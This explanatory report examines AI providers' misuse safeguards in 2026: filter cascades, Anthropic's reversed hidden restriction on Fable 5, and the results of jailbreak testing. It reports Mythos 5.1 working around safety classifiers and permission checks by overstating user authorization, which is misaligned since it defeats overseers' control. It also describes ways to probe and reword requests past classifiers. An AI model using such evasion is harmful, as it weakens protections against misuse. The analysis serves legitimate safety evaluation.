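Meta wrote in *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) that it was developing algorithms to filter harmful answers in its own products before people receive them. It also publishes Llama Guard, which other developers can run to check both prompts and answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes filters on incoming requests about biological and chemical weapons.

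DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, described the controls on its own hosted service in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. After each turn, software checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If one matches, a DeepSeek model reviews the conversation following written instructions, and the service can withdraw the exchange. Like Anthropic's system, this is a cascade, but its first stage is a keyword list instead of a probe. Keyword matching takes little computation, but a harmful message that contains none of the listed words never reaches the review. The downloadable version of R1 includes neither stage, and DeepSeek recommends that people who offer the model to others add similar controls.

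| Company (model or product, year) | Input filters | Output classifiers | Probes | Steering | Weight changes | Response to a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Fable 5 to 5.2, 2026) | In use | In use | In use | Research only | Research only | In use: fallback, block, account action |
| OpenAI (GPT-5, 2025) | In use | In use | Not disclosed | Research only | Not disclosed | In use: block, account action |
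| Google DeepMind (Gemini, 2026) | In use | In use | In use | Research only | Not disclosed | In use: block with a reason; not disclosed for probes |
| Meta (Meta's AI products, 2023) | Not disclosed | In use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | In use: removes the answer |
| xAI (Grok 4, 2025) | In use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | In use: block |
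| DeepSeek (R1 service, 2025) | In use | In use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | In use: withdraws the exchange |

"Not disclosed" means that the documents described above don't mention the control. The company may still use it or describe it elsewhere. The documents also differ in age. OpenAI has released the GPT-6 models since its GPT-5 card, and Google has released Gemini 4 since the probe paper, so either company may have changed its system. The table is therefore a poor guide to which company is safest, and it may make a company that publishes little look less safe than it is.

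The steering column lists no disclosed use of steering to restrict customers, because Anthropic abandoned its plan to use steering and adapters on Fable 5. Anthropic does steer models in its own tests. Before releasing Mythos 5, it steered the model to reduce its awareness of being graded, which changed how the model communicated during coding tasks. OpenAI steered GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and Google DeepMind researchers have run steering experiments on Gemini.

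This pattern may exist partly because a company can add a classifier to a finished model, adjust its threshold and remove it again without changing the model's answers to requests the classifier doesn't flag. Steering can affect answers to unrelated requests, as the experiments on refusal showed, so the company would have to test the whole model again.

### Why a second check may add little

Companies use several controls because each one misses some attacks. If two checks each examine every request and miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both.

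But mistakes are often related. Let $s$ be the share of attacks that use a disguise no check recognizes, and let $m$ be the share of the remaining attacks that each check misses independently. Then $n$ checks together miss

$$s + (1-s)\,m^n$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $m = 0.053$, each check still misses about 10% of attacks by itself, but two together miss 5.3% and three miss 5.0%. Adding more checks of this kind never brings the figure below 5%. The real situation is worse than this average because an attacker who discovers the disguise can use it every time.

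Fable 5's cyber system has two stages. The second stage examines only the requests that the first stage, a probe, passes on, so an attack succeeds if *either* stage clears it. Suppose that the probe misses 2% of attacks and the second stage clears 5% of the attacks it receives. The share that gets through is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.069$, which is more than either stage misses alone. Only the false positive rates multiply. If the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the second stage blocks 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests.

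The alternative is to run both checks on everything and let either one block. With the same error rates, and assuming unrelated mistakes, the two arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | Attacks that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade, second check sees only flagged requests | 6.9% | 0.05% |
| Both checks see everything, either can block | 0.1% | 6.0% |

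These numbers are hypothetical, but the tradeoff applies to cascades generally. A cascade makes it practical to use a strict first check without blocking as many legitimate users. However, the two stages aren't independent obstacles to an attacker, so counting them as separate layers of defense overestimates the protection they provide.

Controls outside the cascade also make Fable 5 harder to misuse. The model itself may refuse, and if it doesn't, Anthropic may notice the misuse afterward and close the account. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also lists a bounty program, intelligence about attackers, procedures for responding quickly to a new jailbreak, and vetting for anyone who wants an exemption from the classifiers. Some of these help even when every automatic check has failed. For example, a bounty hunter's report can lead Anthropic to retrain the classifiers before many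 other people find the same jailbreak.

### Where blind spots overlap

Shared training data is one reason two checks can miss the same attacks. If the harmful examples don't include a certain kind of attack, a probe and a classifier trained on them may both miss it. Checks of different types seem to have fewer misses in common, which is why a probe and an external classifier work well together even though both learn from similar data.

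The checks also follow the same rules. Since Fable 5.1, a person who has stolen a company's source code can ask for help finding flaws in it, just as the company's own engineers can. If the request looks like ordinary code review, every classifier that works correctly will allow it. Adding another classifier with the same rules wouldn't help, but a control that uses other information, such as the account's history, might.

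Misuse spread thinly over many conversations can get past input filters, probes and exchange classifiers because no single exchange looks harmful. Reviewing whole accounts helps, unless the attacker also uses several accounts.

Other controls depend on the model's cooperation. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Refusal training and self-assessment could fail together in a model that does this.

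Stealing a model's weights would bypass every control that runs on Anthropic's servers. In June, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, but did not think such states were prioritizing this.

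## What happened when Anthropic announced restrictions that users could not see?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. In the launch post, it said that requests on three subjects, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, would go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and it promised to tell users each time this happened. A fourth subject appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

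The hidden restrictions applied to frontier LLM development (work on the most advanced large language models). Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (a model's first and longest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and chip design. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively and without notifying the user. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed that Anthropic had never announced silent interventions of this kind before.

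Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so most customers would never have encountered it. But if every organization sent the same amount of traffic, the restriction would have affected at least about 30% of requests at those organizations. AI developers probably send much more traffic than average, which would lower that share, but some might still have encountered the restriction regularly.

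### The protest and the reversal

Critics found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and open-source researchers who usually don't. Some customers already had reason to distrust Anthropic. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that it quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it worse.

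Understanding AI reports that late on Wednesday evening, June 10, Anthropic agreed to give requests about frontier LLM development the same visible fallback as requests about other restricted subjects. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

The company also warned of more false positives, because people can work around a visible safeguard more easily and the classifiers would have to cover a wider range of requests to compensate. Users could report mistakes through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in the apps or an appeal form for the API.

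Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. Users had little time to try the new version, because Fable 5 became unavailable after the US export-control order of June 12.

### What was running?

The original card listed prompt modification, steering vectors and PEFT after the words "methods such as" and joined them with "or", so Anthropic might have used one of them, all three or something else. The wording doesn't establish that any customer ever received a steered answer.

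Anthropic did run some version of the restriction, because the revised card refers to the version "we launched". Anthropic describes it there as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That description could fit any of the three methods, because a provider can attach an adapter while serving a request.

The most specific evidence comes from the card's assessment of model welfare, which considers whether Claude might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic left a description of two concerns in that assessment after it replaced the safeguard. One was that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the affected copies of Mythos 5 showed apparent distress. Anthropic tracked the apparent distress with probes and outward signs, and found no increase in the launched version compared with the model without the safeguard.

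The other concern was that the restriction might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some concerns. These stated preferences are weak evidence that the model experiences anything, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states.

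The failed prototypes suggest that Anthropic had trouble making the model worse at one subject without disrupting its reasoning, which fits the side effects of steering and adapters in published experiments. But a badly written instruction can also confuse a model, so the failures don't show which method Anthropic used either.

### Anthropic's reasons for the restriction

Anthropic gave two reasons for limiting this subject. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, a concern it had raised in its February 2026 risk report. It also wanted to enforce its terms of service, which already prohibit using Claude to build competing models. Those terms do little to restrain a company willing to break them, but a technical restriction still applies to it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Anthropic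 later said its main target was foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless.

In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz sees a tension between this assessment and the restrictions, but the two are compatible, since a model can save a rival's engineers a lot of time without replacing any of them. Still, Anthropic restricted this subject well before the model reached the company's own threshold for dangerous automated research.

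Neither reason requires secrecy, which Anthropic explained only when it withdrew the policy, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed the company to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

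### Would secrecy have stopped attackers?

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), by an outside commentator, had already made much of this argument. Attackers can learn from a visible block and reword the request. The UK AI Security Institute's boundary-point jailbreaking automates this process, relying only on whether a classifier flags each prompt. Anthropic's silent self-assessment flags avoid this problem. If Fable 5 gives a slightly worse answer instead of visibly blocking the request, the attacker has no clear signal.

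Mowshowitz makes the same point and adds that a provider has to flag a much wider range of requests to make up for the feedback. Some users were soon sharing tips for getting interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) past the classifiers, such as never using the word "improve". Mowshowitz assumes most of them were joking, but an attacker could seriously search for such wordings.

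Hiding the restriction would have slowed this search but not ended it. Suppose Fable 5 normally completes a training-code task in 60% of attempts, but in only 40% under the hidden restriction. An attacker would need about 95 attempts with each of two wordings to tell which one avoids the restriction, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With a visible fallback, a single attempt can reveal whether a wording works. A well-funded AI developer could still afford a few hundred attempts, and much of this work has results that a program can measure, such as how fast the training code runs.

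Commenters on the essay disagreed about how hard this would be. One thought that Chinese developers would learn the pattern within a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted that someone who had never used the unrestricted model could recognize the restricted one. The second commenter has a point about subtle changes, but an attacker can compare the answers to two wordings of the same task without knowing how good the unrestricted model is, and that is enough.

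Ordinary researchers usually ask a question once and aren't running experiments on the model. A hidden restriction can therefore mislead them for longer than it misleads a determined competitor, even though they have the least reason to evade it.

According to its developer documentation, Anthropic now charges for refusals on frontier LLM development, even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts at circumvention. The charge probably deters few serious attackers. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused prompts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200 if Anthropic charged only for the input.

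Anthropic could also have flagged these requests silently, as it does with self-assessment, and acted against the account later. Honest users would then have received the answers they paid for. But a rival developer would also have received Fable's full help until Anthropic acted, and could then have opened another account.

### What secrecy does to everyone else

When a visible safeguard makes a mistake, the user can complain. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits such complaints with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. If nobody knows that the classifier flagged a request, the company loses these reports and much of the pressure to improve. One person who commented after the reversal had been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that they wouldn't have noticed the switch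 without the message.

Safety researchers had particular reason to worry, because they use coding agents heavily and their work can look much like ordinary model development. Someone studying how to make a model safer during pretraining, for example, needs a pretraining pipeline. The commentator asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the restriction, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Understanding AI reported that other critics worried about academics who test models. A hidden restriction could lower a model's benchmark score without the tester knowing.

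The restriction could also have spread to new subjects without anyone outside Anthropic noticing. Users might see that answers had become worse, but they couldn't distinguish a wider restriction from an ordinary decline in quality. Changes to the visible version are easier to track. Anthropic's later support page for Fable 5 and 5.1 adds kernel development (writing the low-level programs that run on AI chips) to the examples of restricted work. Both lists contain only examples, so the restriction may not have expanded, but anyone can see the new entry and test it.

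Users can also suspect the restriction far more often than it applies. Suppose Fable 5 gives poor answers to 10% of ordinary requests and 60% of flagged ones. A researcher who believes that the classifier flags 2% of their requests should attribute about 11% of their poor answers to the safeguard. For a user whose requests are flagged at the average rate of 0.03%, the figure is below 0.2%. But users can't look up their own rate, so anyone whose work is close to what the classifier flags has to guess it.

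Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic misjudged the tradeoff. He argues that a visible fallback on 0.3% of requests, ten times as many as the hidden restriction affects, would do less damage than a hidden restriction that makes people worry about 3% of them. Users who get the fallback still have a good model and know which one it is.

Hidden restrictions also make the model harder to investigate. Anthropic considers in its system card the risk that Claude might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI developers. If a developer had caught Fable 5 writing suspiciously poor training code, it couldn't easily have told whether the model was misbehaving or the safeguard was working as intended. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made this complaint more bluntly in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without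 notice "categorically misaligned".

In Anthropic's defense, Mowshowitz points out that every AI company already inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. Anthropic also disclosed the general policy, although it hid each use of it. But training gives every customer the same model, so a tester's results apply to everyone else, whereas a restriction that depends on a classifier can weaken the answers someone else gets without affecting the tester's.

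### Why were cyberattacks and biology different?

If secrecy makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic had more reason to use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons than for AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle and describes a hypothetical case in which Fable 5 pretends to search a service for flaws and reports only trivial ones. Lambert instead asked in Interconnects why AI research did not get a visible classifier like the other subjects.

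Anthropic's statement did not resolve this. Its argument about false positives applied at least as well to biology, where the launch classifiers sent most requests to Opus 4.8.

A company may avoid silent degradation for cyber and biology requests because a weakened response still contains some help. With 20% less help, a rival's training run may get roughly 20% less acceleration, but the remaining 80% may be enough for a weapon, so a company would rather withhold the stronger model's answer completely. Mistakes would also be more dangerous, since a defender who wrongly received the fake search might conclude that a hospital's software was safe, and a biologist might follow a subtly bad laboratory protocol. These are good reasons, but they also mean that the security argument for silent degradation applies less generally than it first seems.

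### Objections that visibility did not answer

The reversal satisfied people who mainly objected to the secrecy. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved and defended the restriction itself, arguing that a company can reasonably refuse to let rivals build competing models with its product. Lambert had accepted the visible cyber and biology filters as within Anthropic's rights, although he accused the company of using safety to entrench its market position.

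Others objected to any restriction on AI research. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restrictions on AI research altogether. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect said that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. The new version was in one respect worse for these critics, because the visible classifiers would flag more legitimate work. Fortune (2026) also noted that the downgrades would continue.

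Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had its safety policy backwards because it could still use its best model to advance the frontier while limiting everyone else. This would increase the imbalance of power. He proposed that the leading lab stop using its top model for frontier research and let others use it, so that the frontier would stay where it was.

That last step doesn't follow, because another company could use the model to catch up with Anthropic and then overtake it. But Howard's criticism does show that Anthropic's case depends on which danger the restriction is meant to address. A restriction that exempts Anthropic is only a partial answer to the overall pace of AI development. If the danger is that less careful companies will catch up, the exemption makes sense to anyone who believes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

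## How well do the deployed safeguards hold under attack?

When Anthropic explained its hidden restriction, it said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it. Fable 5's cyber safeguard was visible from the start. Before launch, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and several outside firms tried to bypass it.

### What counts as a success?

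A success rate means little unless one knows what the testers counted. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak works with probability $p$, independently of the others. Someone who makes $n$ attempts then succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice the chance may be higher, because attackers learn from their failures, or lower, because they repeat ideas that can't work. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows up to $n$ attacks, and the model passes only if none of them gets harmful help.

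Testers can also measure how much skilled work a jailbreak takes, which separates good safeguards from bad ones even when all of them can be broken. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did for another, and the two were released six months apart.

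The harm from a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker gets from it. A task-specific jailbreak works for only one job, unlike a universal one, and an answer to a single hacking question is much less useful than a finished attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, in late 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organizations, with the model doing most of the work. Anthropic therefore tests whether attackers can get Fable 5 to carry out long tasks as well as answer single questions.

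In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates jailbreaks on four scales: how much they add to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks they work on, how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily someone could find them. It would rate a jailbreak "critical" if it were bad on all four scales and worked on a powerful model. The company says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. It evidently rates the technique that led to US export controls in June as less than critical.

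### The attacks on Fable 5

For most of the June tests, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or building ransomware. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. These are the main results in Anthropic's June card:

| Attackers | Target | Effort | Result |
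| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
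| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | A working Firefox exploit |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

Anthropic ran both bounties with Gray Swan, a company that specializes in testing AI systems by attacking them. Participants worked inside Claude Code, where they could write their own system prompt and use other tools and models, as long as the model under test did the key intellectual work. Anthropic estimates that the public bounty's 100,000 attempts took around 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each, so most of them can't have been elaborate. Both successes were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and the attackers had to tailor their approach to the particular question. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by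 the hour to keep them interested.

The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. When the safeguards blocked it, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5. This is the best comparison in the card because the attacker was the same each time. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% success rate against Fable 5 a significant weakness, since some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses.

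The UK institute received the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks. The model sometimes completed several harmful steps, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long task. The institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 launched.

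Two other firms had no success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of the tasks.

### Why did some testers succeed where others failed?

The institute succeeded within hours while 2,000 submissions to the private bounty failed, but the bounty had a stricter standard for success. It rewarded completed tasks, and the institute's first jailbreak only produced answers to single questions, so it would probably not have won anything.

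The unnamed partner also tested single requests, but none of its jailbreaks worked. They were already public, so Anthropic could have trained its classifiers to recognize them, whereas the institute's experts developed a new one. Blocking every known jailbreak doesn't show that a safeguard will block new ones.

Bounty participants also had less access than a real attacker could have. They had no programming interface, which paying customers do have, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They couldn't go back after a block, and they had less time than a real attacker can take. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and adds that the private bounty was short and that having to verify participants reduced the number of attempts.

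The lack of successful attacks in the private bounty is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if every submission had been an independent trial, 2,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a more than 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

Most of the testing came from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is a reasonable substitute, but it needed its own probe, which may miss different attacks than Fable 5's probe does. The two models may also differ in what they refuse without the safeguards.

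Trajectory Labs had the most success with a complete task, using one strategy to get a working exploit for a flaw in Firefox. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but they didn't work on other tasks. The firm spent five days adapting the Firefox strategy, which it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards, so the total work took longer than that. It spent roughly five more days using an automated technique to look for a universal jailbreak and did not find one.

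Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The results roughly match that. The safeguards stopped known jailbreaks and most casual attackers, and for a few days they limited experts to partial or narrow successes. A state or a well-funded criminal group can easily fund a few days of expert work. Against such attackers, much depends on how soon Anthropic notices a working jailbreak and how fast it can repair the classifiers.

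Bounties can also miss universal jailbreaks that outside experts find, as happened with one of Anthropic's earlier cascades.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic ran its automated attacker again for the September release and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It had changed the test since June by removing two tasks, adding seven, improving the isolation of the test environment, replacing the model that checks for cheating and settling on eight runs per model. The company reran Fable 5 on the new version, so the two models' September results can be compared with each other but not with June's 5%.

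The rules had changed too. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 was supposed to block. In September, Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 24 code files with known flaws. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws, and in some cases to write inputs that demonstrate them, but never to produce a working exploit. None of these answers counted as failures under the September rules, though some might have under the June rules.

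Gray Swan also asked 200 questions in ordinary chat, half harmful and half dual-use. Its attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

Trajectory Labs' results are harder to classify. In about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, the firm found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted work. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 had mostly answered requests that its rules allow, without being told what they were for. In four of those sessions, the testers did complete a working exploit with help from a weaker model.

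Anthropic doesn't regard this as a serious failure, because it expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. That may well be right, especially since one of the four exploits was for a famous flaw from 2021. Anthropic could test this expectation by giving the same testers only the weaker model. If they took much longer, it would mean Fable 5.1 had given help that no classifier following the current rules would have stopped.

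The September results can't show whether Fable 5.2, which blocks far fewer requests, is equally robust. That depends on whether Anthropic made the classifiers more accurate or accepted more risk.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

OpenAI's GPT-5 card did not mention probes, but the company has used them since GPT-5.6 under the name "activation classifiers". In higher-risk settings, when a probe detects that GPT-6 Astra may be about to write something harmful, OpenAI's system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Probes also help select conversations about biology and cybersecurity for closer review by a reasoning model.

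OpenAI tested the model both with and without these outer safeguards. For the tests without them, it used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| Biology, most severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
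| Violence, most severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |

OpenAI's older models were bound to do badly because the attacker models it used were instructed to jailbreak them, so the very large measured improvement probably overstates the real one. OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognize the attackers it was trained against. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's high scores may come from refusing too many requests in general.

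The second kind of test covered the model and its safeguards together. Old cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, no longer produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours (23 years) on a single Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the computation used by the attacking models.

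Four private firms also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock something the rules forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's skill survived. These firms had better access than the participants in Anthropic's bounties, because they could learn which stage of the system had blocked them. OpenAI's own searchers had even better access. They could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, and they found new jailbreaks. Access may not fully explain the difference, but the four firms' results do not show that there were no jailbreaks to find.

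Most of this evidence is about cyberattacks. For biology, the nonprofit SecureBio tested a safeguarded version of Astra on harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also answered fewer of the harmless ones (95.3%, down from 99%). The 17% it didn't refuse is not a jailbreak rate. SecureBio decided for itself which requests were harmful, and it had noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives can vary widely in risk.

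### Is one company's system harder to break than another's?

The UK institute has tested both companies' safeguards. In the spring, its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that finding the jailbreak took about six hours. After more than two days on Fable 5, the institute had only partial success in long tasks.

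But the institute says that the two days it spent on Fable 5 don't measure relative robustness and aren't directly comparable with its other tests. It had little time and had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks, so some of that time went into preparation that a second team might not need. It also tested GPT-5.5 with queries from OpenAI, and there is no sign that it used the same queries on Fable 5.

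The companies' own numbers aren't comparable either. Anthropic's 5% is the share of tasks that an attacker completed against the whole system. OpenAI's 91.5% is the share of prompts that the model refused without its outer safeguards. Google's published error rates for its Gemini probes come from fixed prompts, not from people attacking a product, and they predate Gemini 4. A fair comparison would need the same attackers to spend the same time on the same tasks, with the same access to each system. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it is working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks. That would help people describe jailbreaks consistently, but it wouldn't make the tests equally demanding.

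Tests on cyberattacks are also weak evidence of how well safeguards hold against other misuse. In the same months that the cyber safeguards did well in tests, self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

### Do internal controls work better than external ones?

The product tests can't show how much the probe contributed, because the attackers faced every control at once. When the automated attacker failed against Fable 5, the model may have refused, or the probe and the classifier may have blocked the exchange together. The 5% is therefore a result for the whole system.

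Anthropic could better isolate the effect of Fable 5's blocking classifiers by running the same attacker on Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks those classifiers. The June card instead compares Fable 5 with older Opus models, which differ from it in both training and safeguards. Since the older models could usually do the tasks, the drop from 57% to 5% almost certainly reflects stronger restrictions rather than weaker skills, but it doesn't show whether those restrictions are in the weights or in the safeguards around them.

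The card does compare Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The extra classifiers made no measurable difference, probably because refusal training already handles most plain requests and the classifiers cover only a few subjects. Adding the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat app raised Fable 5's figure to 98.51%. The instructions also raised Fable 5.1's figure from 94.67% to 99.53% when it was tested without its production classifiers. A few paragraphs of instructions can evidently prevent many harmful responses that training doesn't, at least when nobody is trying to get around them.

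OpenAI's record is weaker evidence about whether activation classifiers help. The UK institute took six hours to break the safeguards on GPT-5.5, which did not yet include these classifiers. OpenAI added them with GPT-5.6, and four firms then failed to find a qualifying jailbreak for Astra. But OpenAI also extended its protection against known universal jailbreaks at the time of GPT-5.6, and then trained Astra itself to refuse more reliably. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

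The most direct public evidence is an older test, published by Sharma and colleagues in 2025. In it, 86% of machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded against refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded after the researchers added two external classifiers. This result favors adding external controls to an internal one. But a fixed set of prompts is easier to block than a live attack, because the attackers don't adapt to the new setup. In a better test, researchers would switch off one control at a time and give new attackers several days with each version.

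No company has published an attack test, even of a whole product, in which steering is used to restrict customers. The closest laboratory result is for activation capping, which was tested with fixed prompts on open-weight models, so no attacker could adapt to the cap.

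## What do the controls cost in computing, upkeep and blocked work?

A company could stop more attacks by setting its classifiers to flag more, but legitimate users would get most of the extra flags, because harmful requests are so rare.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. Each day it flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 54 is correct. Better detection would barely raise that share, because there are only five more harmful exchanges to find. The classifier would need a false-positive rate about fifty times lower for half of its flags to be correct.

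Most users would never notice a classifier wrongly flagging 0.05% of exchanges, but this average doesn't show how unevenly the mistakes fall. If virologists send 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges and get half of the wrong flags, the classifier wrongly flags 25% of their exchanges and about 0.025% of everyone else's. At 20 exchanges a day, a virologist gets five wrong flags daily, while anyone else gets about one every 200 days.

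### How often Fable 5 falls back

According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the safeguards are supposed to catch, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

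The safeguards affected biologists much more than the average user, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Claude could switch models on a user's first message, and cites a complaint about Claude Code from Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. This may be the cause, since a folder of epidemic data could trigger the classifiers even when the user has typed only a greeting.

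Anthropic's August update took several weeks. The company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, retrained the classifier, asked internal and external experts for comments, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors more support with clinical work. It still handed virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

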